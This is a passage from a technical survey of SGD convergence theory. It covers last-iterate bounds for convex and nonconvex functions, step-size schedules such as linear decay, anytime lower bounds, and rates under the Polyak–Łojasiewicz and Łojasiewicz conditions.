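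For general smooth nonconvex functions under bounded variance, Chae and Kim (2026), in *Understanding Schedule-Free Methods in Nonconvex Optimization*, prove the optimal worst-case rate for the points y_t. Without warm-up, adding up their one-step inequalities bounds the average of E‖∇f(y_t)‖² by

2Δ/((1 − β)γT) + (1 − β)Lγσ²,

plus a term of order σ² ln T/T. This is the classical bound for plain SGD with step size (1 − β)γ. A constant γ therefore still leaves a noise floor in the bound, and the 1/√T rate requires γ to be of order 1/√T. "Schedule-free" means that the step size need not change during the run, but in this theorem its best value still depends on T.

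Earlier analyses were more limited. *Analysis of Schedule-Free Nonconvex Optimization* (Brown, 2025) gives a bound of order 1/ln T on the smallest squared gradient norm for exact gradients with a constant step size and uniform averaging. Chae and Kim argue that the proof works only for β = 1, which people seldom use. They also point out that an analysis by Ahn and colleagues reaches an optimal rate only after modifying the method, for example by drawing β at random at every step.

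None of these results gives a rate for the usual output x_T when β < 1. Chae and Kim computed worst cases numerically and found that the gradients at the averaged points x_t can be larger than those at y_t. Drori and Shamir's impossibility theorem applies to the outputs of both EMA and schedule-free SGD with fixed parameters, because both methods meet its two conditions.

Averaging still works well in practice, alone or together with decay. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* tests both on an image generator with 675 million parameters, using variants of AdamW instead of plain SGD. Decay without an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights did not beat a constant step size with EMA. Adding a late cosine decay to EMA improved image quality from four of five starting points and slightly reduced it from the fifth. The schedule-free variant beat a constant step size with EMA at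 every checkpoint compared, and it does not require the user to choose when to start the decay.

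## Last-iterate guarantees for convex functions

For general smooth nonconvex functions, no schedule fixed in advance makes the gradient at the last iterate small. For convex functions, even a constant step size does so if it is small enough for the number of steps. A differentiable function is convex if its graph never goes below any of its tangent planes:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ for all x and y.

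If f has a minimiser x*, taking y = x* gives

f(x) − f(x*) ≤ ⟨∇f(x), x − x*⟩ ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖·‖x − x*‖.

The gradient at each step therefore limits how far f is above its minimum. Nonconvex functions have no such limit. On the upper flat end of Drori and Shamir's S-shaped function, for example, the slope is zero but the function is 1 above its minimum.

### Why the gradient never grows without noise

To prove that gradient descent with step size 1/L never increases the gradient norm, Diakonikolas and Wang use an inequality that holds for every convex L-smooth function:

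‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(y) − f(x) − ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩).

To derive it, we fix x and subtract the linear function ⟨∇f(x), z⟩ from f(z). The result is still convex and L-smooth, and its gradient vanishes at z = x, so x minimises it. Applying the earlier inequality ‖∇f(y)‖² ≤ 2L(f(y) − inf f) to this function gives the claim.

Writing the inequality for both orders of x and y and adding the two gives a property called cocoercivity:

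‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖² ≤ L⟨∇f(x) − ∇f(y), x − y⟩.

Now let g be the gradient at x and g⁺ the gradient at the next point, x⁺ = x − g/L. Since x − x⁺ = g/L, cocoercivity becomes ‖g − g⁺‖² ≤ ⟨g − g⁺, g⟩. Expanding both sides leaves

‖g⁺‖² ≤ ⟨g, g⁺⟩ ≤ ‖g‖·‖g⁺‖,

so ‖g⁺‖ ≤ ‖g‖. A similar calculation works for any step size up to 2/L.

The first inequality also shows that each step lowers f by at least (‖g‖² + ‖g⁺‖²)/(2L). Suppose the run reaches a point z after k steps. Every earlier gradient is at least as long as ∇f(z), so f has fallen by at least k‖∇f(z)‖²/L. The remaining gap, f(z) − inf f, is at least ‖∇f(z)‖²/(2L). Together these cannot exceed Δ, which gives the bound mentioned earlier:

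‖∇f(z)‖² ≤ 2LΔ/(2k + 1).

About LΔ/ε² steps are then enough to make the last iterate ε-stationary. This is half as many as in the nonconvex bound, which covers only the best iterate.

No better bound holds for this method. Vernimmen and Glineur use a function of one variable that is linear away from its minimum and a parabola of curvature L near it. If the parabola begins exactly k steps from the start, the slope after k steps equals the initial slope, and the bound holds with equality.

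With noise, a step can increase the gradient norm even on a convex function, so SGD needs a different argument.

### Comparing the last iterate with earlier ones

Shamir and Zhang proved the first general bounds for SGD's last iterate in 2013. They bound the function gap f(x_T) − inf f without requiring f to be smooth. At a kink, such as the one in |x| at 0, SGD uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any line or plane that touches the graph there without going above it. They assume that E‖g_t‖² ≤ G² and that SGD stays in a bounded convex set by moving to the nearest point in the set whenever a step leaves it. With step sizes proportional to 1/√t, their bound on the expected gap is of order log T/√T. The average of the iterates achieves 1/√T, the best rate for any method that uses only gradients.

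The proof compares the last iterate with earlier ones. Kornowski and Shamir (2026), in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*, give a short version for decreasing steps. It is even simpler with a constant step size η, and it then needs no bounded set. Let D be the distance from x_1 to a minimiser, and let x be either that minimiser or a point the run has reached by step k. For j ≥ k,

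‖x_{j+1} − x‖² = ‖x_j − x‖² − 2η⟨g_j, x_j − x⟩ + η²‖g_j‖².

By convexity, the mean of the inner product is at least f(x_j) − f(x). Taking expectations and adding from j = k to T gives

2η Σ E[f(x_j) − f(x)] ≤ E‖x_k − x‖² + η²G²(T − k + 1).

First let x be the minimiser and k = 1. The average expected gap over the whole run is then at most D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

Next let x = x_k, so that the distance on the right is zero. Then, for any k, the average of f from step k onward exceeds f(x_k) by at most ηG²/2, so later iterates are on average not much worse than x_k.

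Now let A_n be the average of E f(x_t) over the last n iterates, and drop the oldest of them, x_k. The average over the others is

A_{n−1} = A_n + (A_n − E f(x_k))/(n − 1) ≤ A_n + ηG²/(2(n − 1)).

Repeating this until only x_T is left gives

E f(x_T) − inf f ≤ D²/(2ηT) + (ηG²/2)(1 + [1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1)]).

The sum in square brackets is about ln T, which produces the logarithm. For T = 10,000 and η = D/(G√T), the bound is 0.01DG for the average over the run and 0.059DG for the last iterate. Dividing the step size by about three lowers the last-iterate bound to 0.033DG.

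The proof uses convexity twice, and only the second use has no counterpart for nonconvex functions. For these functions, the gradient at x_j does not bound f(x_j) − f(x_k), so f can be much steeper at later iterates than at earlier ones.

### The logarithm is unavoidable for standard steps

Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2018), in *Tight analyses for non-smooth stochastic gradient descent*, prove that the logarithm cannot be removed for steps of 1/√t. For every T, they construct a convex function on the unit ball in T dimensions, with slopes of at most 1, on which T such steps, taken without noise, end with a gap of at least log T/(32√T).

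Their function is the maximum of many linear functions, all of which are zero at the origin, where the run starts. Each step moves mainly along a coordinate that no earlier step has used, which lowers the linear function that is currently active. But the later linear functions slope upward in that coordinate, so f rises at every one of the T steps and the last iterate is worse than the starting point. Each rise is at least 1/(32√T) divided by roughly the number of steps left, which gives the same fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as in the upper bound.

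The constant is small, however. The lower bound exceeds 1/√T only when ln T is above 32, which means about 8 × 10¹³ steps.

Averaging removes the logarithm only if the average includes enough iterates. Any weighted average of the last k iterates still has a gap of at least ln(T/k)/(32√T) on this function, so k must be a constant fraction of T. Harvey and colleagues also show that, for noise of bounded size, the last iterate has a gap of order log T·log(1/Λ)/√T with probability at least 1 − Λ.

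A function is strongly convex if it curves upward at least as fast as some fixed parabola. For strongly convex functions with kinks, steps of 1/t give the last iterate a rate of log T/T, and Harvey and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of log T/(4T). The best possible rate is 1/T, which the average over the last half of the run achieves. (Smooth strongly convex functions have better last-iterate guarantees.)

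These examples need many dimensions. Liu and Lu (2021), in *The Convergence Rate of SGD's Final Iterate*, prove a lower bound of order log d/√T for any dimension d ≤ T, with step sizes of either 1/√t or a constant 1/√T. In their example, the iterate stays at a kink for the first T − d steps, because zero is a valid subgradient there, and then follows a d-dimensional version of the earlier construction. Koren and Segal conjectured that the logarithm disappears in one dimension, and Liu and Lu prove this for functions that are linear or nearly linear.

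### Why linear decay removes it

In the comparison proof, dropping an iterate when n − 1 others remain costs ηG²/(2(n − 1)). The cost is highest near the end. For T = 10,000, more than half of the logarithm comes from the last hundred iterates, so the remedy is to take smaller steps there. With linear decay,

η_t = η_0(T + 1 − t)/T,

the step size is proportional to the number of steps left. Each iterate then costs an amount of order η_0G²/T to drop, and the T costs add up to order η_0G², without a logarithm. Repeating the proof with averages weighted by step size gives a gap of at most about

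D²/(η_0T) + η_0G²

for large T. With η_0 = D/(G√T), this is 2DG/√T, only twice the bound for the average iterate with a constant step size. The classical nonconvex bound covers a random iterate, and under it linear decay was slightly worse than a constant step size. In convex problems, the theory does account for the benefit of decay at the last iterate.

Jain, Nagaraj and Netrapalli were the first to remove the logarithm, in 2019. *Last Iterate Convergence of AdaGrad-Norm for Convex Non-Smooth Optimization* (2026) describes their schedule as piecewise constant with a doubling structure. Each phase takes half of the remaining steps, and the step size halves from one phase to the next, so the schedule is a staircase version of linear decay. The same paper notes that the 2019 bounds require a bounded domain.

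Zamani and Glineur introduced linear decay in 2023 for exact subgradients, with a different proof. They compare the iterates with a moving reference point instead of a fixed minimiser. The point starts at the minimiser and moves towards the iterates. At each step it is a weighted average of the minimiser and the iterates so far, so by convexity f at this point is at most the same weighted average of their function values. With suitable weights, all the terms cancel except the last iterate's.

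### Smooth functions and weaker noise assumptions

Liu and Zhou (2023), in *Revisiting the Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods*, extend the moving reference point to noisy gradients, with no bounded domain, and treat smooth and nonsmooth functions together. For L-smooth convex functions under bounded variance, with steps of at most 1/(2L), their main lemma bounds the expected gap after T steps by

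D²/(2 Σ η_t) + 2σ² Σ η_t²/(η_t + … + η_T).

The denominator in the second sum is the total of the current and remaining step sizes. A step therefore does little harm if SGD still has a long way to travel after it. With a constant step size, the second sum is about η ln T, and with linear decay it is at most 2η_0. Taking η_0 as the smaller of 1/(2L) and D/(2σ√T) gives a gap of at most

2LD²/T + 4σD/√T.

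Without noise, this recovers the 1/T rate of gradient descent. According to Liu and Zhou, the best previous rate for the last iterate on smooth convex functions without a bounded domain was T^(−1/3), which Moulines and Bach proved in 2011. If T is unknown, Liu and Zhou use steps of order 1/√t, and the noise term gains a factor of log T. If the noise has Gaussian-like tails, similar bounds hold with high probability.

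Because ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − inf f), any bound on f(x_T) − inf f also bounds the gradient at the last iterate. With linearly decaying step sizes, the resulting bound on E‖∇f(x_T)‖² is of order L²D²/T + LσD/√T.

Garrigos and colleagues drop the bounded-variance assumption when every example's loss is convex and L-smooth, as in least-squares regression. Their bound uses only σ*², the variance of the stochastic gradient at a minimiser. With η = 1/(CL√T) and C ≥ 2, the expected gap at the last iterate is at most

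9CLD²/√T + 67σ*² ln(T + 1)/(CL√T).

The proof bounds the size of the stochastic gradients elsewhere by σ*² plus a multiple of the function gap, much as expected smoothness does. As in the nonconvex proof, the extra term compounds, here producing a factor of T^φ with φ = 2ηL/(1 + ηL). This factor stays bounded if η is at most of order 1/ln T. The constants are large. If L = D = σ* = 1, the initial gap is at most 1/2, but even with the best C the bound takes more than 100,000 steps to fall below 1/2.

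SGD converges faster when σ* is close to zero. When σ* = 0, a case known as interpolation, a single point minimises every example's loss, as can happen when a model has enough parameters to fit all its data. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) prove a rate of 1/T + σ*/√T for the last iterate, up to logarithmic factors, with a step size tuned to σ*. This matches the known rate for the average iterate.

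Some applications need the larger step size 1/L, such as the Kaczmarz method for linear equations, which solves one randomly chosen equation exactly at each step. For this step size under interpolation, Attia and colleagues proved a rate of only 1/√T. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) improves this to 1/T, up to logarithmic factors, for every constant step size below 2/L. A lower bound of order 1/T shows that little further improvement is possible.

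### The gradient at the last iterate under noise

The results above bound the gradient using the function gap, and they depend on the distance D. *Optimal Last-Iterate Bounds for Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximation* (Tamizholi, Chandak and Singh, 2026) bounds E‖∇f(x_t)‖² directly. Its theorem covers a wider family of methods in which a noise-free step never increases the distance between two points, as is true of gradient steps on smooth convex functions when η ≤ 2/L. With steps proportional to 1/√t and bounded variance, the expected squared gradient norm at the last iterate is of order log² t/√t.

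Their proof, given below for a constant step size η ≤ 1/L, compares SGD with a noise-free run that starts from one of SGD's iterates.

1. At step ℓ, start a second run from x_ℓ that uses exact gradients. By cocoercivity, the exact parts of the steps never push the two runs apart, so only noise separates them. The squared difference between their gradients is at most Lησ² on average over steps ℓ to T. This is the noise floor from the classical guarantee.
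2. The gradient of the noise-free run never grows beyond its value at x_ℓ. Over steps ℓ to T, the root-mean-square gradient of SGD is therefore at most σ√(Lη) above its value at step ℓ.
3. Drop the iterates one at a time, as in the proof for function values. When n iterates remain, dropping the oldest raises the root-mean-square gradient by at most σ√(Lη)/(n − 1).

At the end only x_T is left, and

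√(E‖∇f(x_T)‖²) ≤ √(average of E‖∇f(x_t)‖² over the run) + σ√(Lη)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T − 1)).

Tamizholi and colleagues bound the average through the distance to a minimiser. The classical guarantee works equally well, because it bounds the same average by 2Δ/(ηT) + Lησ² without using convexity. Substituting it gives a last-iterate guarantee that depends only on L, Δ, σ and T, the kind that Drori and Shamir rule out for nonconvex functions. Only the comparison with the noise-free run fails without convexity, because that run's gradient may then grow.

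The logarithm makes this bound considerably larger. With L = Δ = σ = 1 and a million steps, the best constant step size gives a bound of 0.082 for the last iterate, compared with the classical bound of 0.0028 on the average squared gradient. Linear decay removes the logarithm here too. For large T and the best η_0, the same calculation gives E‖∇f(x_T)‖² of at most about 27σ√(LΔ/T), roughly ten times the classical bound. Drori and Shamir's lower bound for convex quadratics is also of order 1/√T, so this dependence on T is the best possible for SGD with such a schedule.

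Tamizholi and colleagues consider two other kinds of noise. Under the strong growth condition, where the noise vanishes with the gradient, step sizes that decrease very slowly bring the rate as close to 1/t as desired. If the noise variance may grow with ‖x_t‖², the rate can be nearly 1/√t, but only if the squared step sizes have a finite sum.

Without expected smoothness, the expected squared gradient can grow without limit. For example, let f(u, v) = Lv²/2, and let the noise in each coordinate be proportional to u. Since f does not depend on u, only the noise changes u, and each step multiplies E u² by slightly more than 1. When the steps decrease more slowly than 1/√t, E u² grows without limit. The noise in v grows with it, and so does the expected squared gradient. Rare runs with huge values of u cause this growth, and individual runs may still converge. Expected smoothness excludes this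 example because the noise is unbounded along the line v = 0, where f is at its minimum.

### The price of not knowing the number of steps

Linear decay requires the user to choose the horizon T in advance, whereas an anytime guarantee must hold for the last iterate whenever the run stops. In 2019 Jain and colleagues conjectured that, without knowing T, no step-size sequence gives the last iterate the optimal 1/√T rate. Kornowski and Shamir prove the conjecture. For convex functions with bounded slopes on a bounded domain, the best anytime rate of any fixed schedule is √(log T/T), and the lower bound holds even without noise.

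Kornowski and Shamir first prove that most steps in a good anytime schedule must be close to 1/√t. On a V-shaped function, a run can reach the minimum just before its last step, and if that step has size η, the run ends about η away. Since any step may be the last, all of them must be small. But on a sufficiently shallow parabola, the gap after t steps is at least of order 1/(η_1 + … + η_t), so the sum of the step sizes must grow almost as fast as √t. Kornowski and Shamir then adapt the construction of Harvey and colleagues to any schedule that meets both requirements.

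The matching upper bound uses slightly smaller steps than usual, about D/(G√(t(1 + ln t))), where D now denotes the diameter of the domain. The table lists the proved bounds on the expected gap for T = 10,000 and D = G = 1.

| Output | Step sizes | T known in advance | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average iterate | Constant | Yes | 0.010 |
| Last iterate | Linear decay | Yes | 0.020 |
| Last iterate | Constant, tuned for the last iterate | Yes | 0.033 |
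| Last iterate | About 1/√(t(1 + ln t)) | No | 0.096 |
| Last iterate | About 1/√t | No | 0.224 |

(The differences partly reflect how carefully each proof treats constants, so a lower number doesn't always mean a better schedule.)

An anytime schedule can still be optimal at some stopping times. Running the schedule of Jain and colleagues in successive blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on gives the last iterate the optimal rate at the end of each block, but these times become increasingly rare. Kornowski and Shamir leave open whether a schedule can be optimal at a positive fraction of stopping times. Changing the method also helps. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a version of SGD with momentum whose last iterate achieves the 1/√T rate in expectation without T being fixed in advance.

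Under heavy-tailed noise, whose variance may be infinite, not knowing T can worsen the convergence rate by more than a logarithmic factor. *The Cost of an Unknown Horizon for the Last Iterate* (2026) studies clipped SGD, which shortens stochastic gradients that are too long. It proves that not knowing T lowers the best possible exponent in the convergence rate among guarantees that depend only polylogarithmically on 1/Λ, where Λ is the failure probability.

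Knowing the horizon matters more for gradient norms, even without noise. A method designed for a known number of steps N can guarantee a squared gradient norm of at most 4LΔ/(N + 1)² at its last iterate. Vernimmen and Glineur prove that if a method's coefficients are fixed in advance and do not depend on N, its guarantee cannot stay below cLΔ/N for all large N when c < 1/2. Gradient descent achieves the best possible constant, 1/2, with steps that increase from 1.5/L towards 2/L. Steps of 1/L give a constant of 1.

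The function that is linear and then parabolic explains the limit. The method is still on the linear part at step N if it has travelled too little, and it jumps across the minimum if its latest step is too long. With steps near a/L, these two cases give constants of about 1/a and (a − 1)²/a, which are equal at a = 2.

Vernimmen and Glineur's earlier example does much better than 1/N at almost every stopping time but worse at the others. They prove that if a method has a rate faster than 1/N at infinitely many stopping times, then for every constant C its bound exceeds C/N at some other stopping times. Returning an earlier iterate avoids this problem. A rule that depends only on N, with no gradient comparisons, can choose an iterate with squared gradient norm at most 64LΔ/(N + 1)² for every N.

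### Rates along a single run

Rates in expectation give little information about how fast a single infinite run converges. In *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD*, Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026) find the best almost sure rates for convex functions under expected smoothness. If f is smooth and has a minimiser where the gradient is zero, the function gap at the last iterate is of order t^(−1/3) with probability one, up to logarithmic factors. The rate is t^(−1/4) if no minimiser in the allowed set has zero gradient, as when minimising f(x) = x over x ≥ 0, or if f is nonsmooth and its subgradients have a bounded mean square. Suitable averages of the iterates have a rate of almost t^(−1/2).

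A rough calculation explains the exponents. As in the earlier example with steps of c/√t, bounded variance allows rare shocks that never stop occurring. Here they have size √t and probability about 1/t at step t. With steps t^(−a), a shock moves the iterate by t^(1/2 − a). Near a minimum with zero gradient, f rises with the square of this distance, so the gap becomes t^(1 − 2a). On nearly flat parts of f, SGD can reduce the gap only to about 1/(η_1 + … + η_t), or t^(a − 1). These two gaps are equal at a = 2/3, which gives t^(−1/3). At a minimum on the boundary with a nonzero gradient, f rises in proportion to the distance, so the best a is 3/4, which gives t^(−1/4).

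To make this rigorous, Ou and colleagues spread the shocks out so that the variance stays bounded. Their lower bounds cover all schedules with bounded steps fixed in advance, and adaptive ones that choose η_t before seeing g_t. An average over the run is less sensitive because a single shock affects only a small part of it. The obstacle disappears if large noise values are rare enough. For noise with Gaussian-like tails, the high-probability bounds imply that the last iterate converges almost surely at a rate of t^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

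The rate t^(−1/3) also holds, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, for SGD with constant momentum. Hudiani (2025), in *Convergence Rate for the Last Iterate of Stochastic Gradient Descent Schemes*, extends this result to functions whose gradient changes by at most L·d^γ over a distance d, with 0 < γ ≤ 1. For γ = 1/2, the theorem's best exponent is about −0.2 for plain SGD and about −0.13 with momentum. For γ = 1, the best exponent is the same with or without momentum. The theorem stops covering a run if it reaches the minimum value exactly.

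### Convex and nonconvex functions compared

In the table, f is L-smooth and any noise has bounded variance. The convex results for endless runs also assume that f has a minimiser.

| | Convex | General nonconvex |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient after k exact gradient steps of size 1/L | At most 2LΔ/(2k + 1) | Can be LΔ/2 for every k |
| Average squared gradient over T steps of SGD | Order 1/√T | Order 1/√T |
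| Squared gradient at the last iterate, T known | Order 1/√T with linear decay | No bound from L, Δ, σ and T that tends to zero |
| Squared gradient at the last iterate, T unknown | Order log² T/√T with steps of order 1/√t | No such bound, but small in expectation at most stopping times for a fixed function and start |
| Last iterate of an endless run, with probability one | Function gap of order t^(−1/3), up to logarithms, with suitable steps | Gradient tends to zero under Robbins–Monro steps, but no rate holds for all functions |
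| Average of the iterates as output | Small function gap | Gradient can be large |

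## Strong convexity and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

On a convex function, a small gradient near a minimiser means that f is close to its minimum. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition assumes a similar link directly, without convexity:

‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(x) − inf f) for all x and some μ > 0.

Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the higher f is above its infimum, the steeper it has to be. Polyak introduced the condition in 1963 to prove that gradient descent converges geometrically, as Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016) recount in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*.

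Strong convexity implies the PL condition. A function is μ-strongly convex if, for all x and y,

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖².

Strong convexity with parameter μ > 0 means that f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y. For fixed x, we minimise both sides over y. The left side becomes inf f. The right side is smallest at y = x − ∇f(x)/μ, where it equals f(x) − ‖∇f(x)‖²/(2μ). Rearranging gives the PL condition with the same μ.

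The converse is false even for convex functions. When x has more coordinates than there are data points, the least-squares loss f(x) = ‖Ax − b‖²/2 is constant along some directions, so it is not strongly convex. It still satisfies the PL condition, with μ equal to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of AᵀA.

### Functions that do and do not satisfy it

Karimi and colleagues give the nonconvex example f(x) = x² + 3 sin² x. Its second derivative, 2 + 6 cos 2x, ranges from −4 to 8, and f curves downward between x ≈ 0.96 and x ≈ 2.19. The slope triples from 1.5 to 4.7 as a run moves downhill across this stretch, so the convex argument that gradients never grow does not apply. But the slope is never small while f is large, and f satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. They give μ = 1/32, though the largest value that works is about 0.175.

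The PL condition fails for every μ > 0 on the upper flat end of Drori and Shamir's S-shaped function, where the gradient is zero but the function is above its minimum, so the condition would require 0 ≥ 2μ. For the same reason, a PL function has no saddles, local maxima or suboptimal local minima.

Having only one stationary point does not guarantee the PL condition. The spam filter's loss has only one, but it violates the condition because it flattens out far to the right. The PL inequality holds for w between −1 and 1, with μ = 0.04.

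### A recursion that contains only the gap

For η ≤ 1/L and bounded variance, the one-step inequality from the classical proof is

E[f(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ f(x_t) − (η/2)‖∇f(x_t)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

The PL condition replaces ‖∇f(x_t)‖² with 2μ(f(x_t) − inf f). Subtracting inf f and averaging over x_t then gives, for the expected gap δ_t = E f(x_t) − inf f,

δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ)δ_t + Lη²σ²/2.

The classical proof bounds the gradient at each step by a difference of function values, and these bounds are informative only when summed over many steps. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the gap between the function value and its minimum appears on both sides of the one-step bound. Each step shrinks this gap by a fixed factor and adds a little noise, so the bound applies to every iterate, including the last, without averaging.

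Applying the recursion T − 1 times gives

δ_T ≤ (1 − ημ)^(T−1) Δ + Lησ²/(2μ).

The second term comes from the geometric series 1 + (1 − ημ) + (1 − ημ)² + …, whose sum is 1/(ημ). It is the floor for a constant step size. Since ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − inf f), the gradient at the last iterate satisfies

E‖∇f(x_T)‖² ≤ 2LΔ(1 − ημ)^(T−1) + L²ησ²/μ.

This floor is L/μ times the classical noise floor, and it can be much too high. For x² + 3 sin² x with σ = 1 and η = 0.01, it is about 3.7. The iterates settle near the minimum, where the curvature is close to 8 and the formula for a quadratic gives an expected squared slope of only 0.04. The bound is loose because μ is determined by the worst point on the line, x ≈ 2.2, which late iterates rarely visit.

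### The 1/T rate

Steps of order 1/t remove the floor. Take η_t = 2/(μt + 2L), which is always below 1/L, and write k = 2L/μ. The factor 1 − η_tμ is then (t + k − 2)/(t + k). Multiply the inequality for step t by (t + k)(t + k − 1) and add. The gaps cancel in pairs, and each noise term contributes at most 2Lσ²/μ². What survives is the gap at the last iterate:

δ_T ≤ 4L²Δ/(μ²T²) + 2Lσ²/(μ²T).

Multiplying by 2L gives

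E‖∇f(x_T)‖² ≤ 8L³Δ/(μ²T²) + 4L²σ²/(μ²T).

When SGD on x² + 3 sin² x starts at 2.2 with σ = 1, about 84 million steps guarantee an expected squared slope of at most 0.0001 at the last iterate. Under the classical bound, guaranteeing this for the average over the run takes 44 billion steps.

Drori and Shamir's 1/√T lower bound for convex quadratics doesn't contradict this, because their parabola gets flatter as T grows, so no fixed μ > 0 works for every T. Smoothness also matters. For strongly convex functions with kinks, step sizes of 1/t leave an extra factor of log T in the last iterate's error.

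For strongly convex f, the distance to the minimiser x* obeys a similar recursion:

E‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)E‖x_t − x*‖² + η²σ².

PL functions may have many minimisers, but Karimi and colleagues show that f(x) − inf f is at least a constant multiple of the squared distance from x to the nearest one. (The correct constant is μ/2, not the 2μ at the end of their proof.) So if f(x) − inf f is small at the last iterate, that iterate is close to some minimiser.

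The 1/t schedule is sensitive to μ. For f(x) = 0.05x², where μ = 0.1, a noiseless step of size 1/t multiplies x by 1 − 0.1/t. The gap therefore falls only like t^(−0.2), and reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps. Steps of order 1/t^a with a < 1 are safer because they give a gap of order 1/t^a without knowledge of μ.

### Weaker noise assumptions

Karimi and colleagues prove their 1/T rate by assuming that E‖g_t‖² stays below a constant along the run. This bound can't hold at every x, since the gradient of a PL function grows at least in proportion to the distance from the minimisers. Lei and colleagues obtain the same rate without this assumption when every example's loss is smooth and non-negative.

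Under expected smoothness, the recursion becomes

δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ημ + LAη²)δ_t + LCη²/2.

When η ≤ μ/(2LA), the factor is at most 1 − ημ/2, so the term LAη² no longer compounds over the run. If the noise also vanishes at a minimiser, C can be zero, and the gap shrinks geometrically with a small constant step size. Lei and colleagues prove this for η ≤ μ/L².

A single run converges almost as fast as the average over runs. Liu and Yuan prove that, with step sizes slightly larger than 1/t, the gap at the last iterate falls faster than t^(−(1−ε)) with probability one, for any ε > 0. They state the result for strongly convex functions, but the proof uses only the PL inequality. For general convex functions, the best almost sure rate is about t^(−1/3).

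### Slower rates from Łojasiewicz inequalities

The PL condition is the case β = 1/2 of a family of inequalities,

‖∇f(x)‖ ≥ c(f(x) − inf f)^β, with 1/2 ≤ β ≤ 1.

A larger β allows f to be flatter near its minimum. For example, x⁴ has β = 3/4. The recursion becomes

δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t − (ηc²/2)δ_t^(2β) + Lη²σ²/2,

which still contains only the gap. With steps t^(−θ), noise keeps δ_t at order t^(−θ/(2β)) or above, and descent alone brings it down to order t^(−(1−θ)/(2β−1)). The two match at θ = 2β/(4β − 1), where δ_t is of order t^(−1/(4β−1)). That is t^(−1/2) for x⁴ and t^(−1/3) for β = 1.

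*Almost sure convergence rates of stochastic gradient methods under gradient domination* (Weissmann, Klein and colleagues, 2024) proves rates arbitrarily close to this for the last iterate, in expectation and almost surely, with or without momentum. Its global theorem assumes expected smoothness, L-smoothness and that the inequality holds at every x.

For β > 1/2, however, only constant functions meet these assumptions, as Węgrzyn (2026) proves in *Convergence rate of stochastic gradient descent under Łojasiewicz conditions and polynomially controlled noise*. L-smoothness gives ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ 2L(f(x) − inf f). Combined with the lower bound ‖∇f(x)‖² ≥ c²(f(x) − inf f)^(2β), this implies that f is bounded above. Ekeland's theorem, applied to −f, then gives points where f is close to its supremum and the gradient is close to zero. By the Łojasiewicz inequality, f is also close to its infimum at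 these points, so the supremum and infimum are equal. The function x⁴ fails these assumptions only because it is not L-smooth on the whole line.

Węgrzyn instead requires smoothness on bounded sets and assumes that the iterates stay in a fixed compact convex set with probability one. For x⁴, the second assumption holds if the noise is bounded and the steps are small enough, but it fails if the noise is Gaussian.

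Węgrzyn's simulations use Gaussian noise and a function with β = 1. With steps t^(−3/4), the mean error fell roughly like t^(−0.53), faster than the theorem's guarantee of about t^(−0.25). The test function is strongly convex near its minimum, so using a single exponent for the whole line makes the problem look harder than it is.

### Local versions

Many more functions satisfy a Łojasiewicz inequality near each stationary point x*, with f(x*) in place of inf f. These include all analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Revisited* (2024) notes that the exponent and the constant depend on the stationary point.

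This is enough to rule out the spiralling groove, where a bounded run circles forever. *Convergence of SGD with momentum in the nonconvex case* (2024) proves that, with probability one, the iterates either tend to infinity or converge to a single stationary point. Step sizes of c/t^a with 2/3 < a ≤ 1 satisfy its conditions. The theorem does not give a convergence rate.

Weissmann and colleagues show that SGD started in a good neighbourhood with small enough steps stays there with high probability, and that when it does, the gap shrinks at the same rate as in their global theorem.

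Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved a rate that is conditional in the same way. It applies near a minimum x* with a positive definite Hessian, where f is locally strongly convex, and uses step sizes γ/(t + m)^p with γ and m large enough. For any δ > 0, a run that starts close enough to x* stays near it with probability at least 1 − δ. Given that the run stays near x*, E‖x_t − x*‖² is of order 1/t^p. Since ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ L‖x − x*‖ near the minimum, the expected squared gradient norm has the same rate.

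None of this bounds the time a run takes to reach the neighbourhood. The spam filter's loss is analytic, yet its run from w = 10 needs around 10³⁵ steps. The neighbourhood may also be small. The function x² + 3 sin² x is strongly convex around its minimum only up to |x| ≈ 0.96, but it satisfies the PL inequality on the whole line.

### Dissipative functions

Dissipativity restricts f only far from the origin. It requires constants α, β > 0 (this β is unrelated to the exponent above) such that

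⟨x, ∇f(x)⟩ ≥ α‖x‖² − β for all x.

Far from the origin, the gradient then always pulls the iterates back, but nearer the origin f can have any number of minima. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example f(x) = x² + 10 sin x, with α = 1 and β = 25. This function violates the PL condition because it has a local minimum near x = 3.84, where its value is about 16 higher than at the global minimum near x = −1.31.

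Yu and colleagues study small constant step sizes. Their noise can grow at most linearly with ‖x‖ and must be able to push the iterate into any region. The distribution of x_t then converges to a unique stationary distribution π from every start. For any function φ that grows at most linearly,

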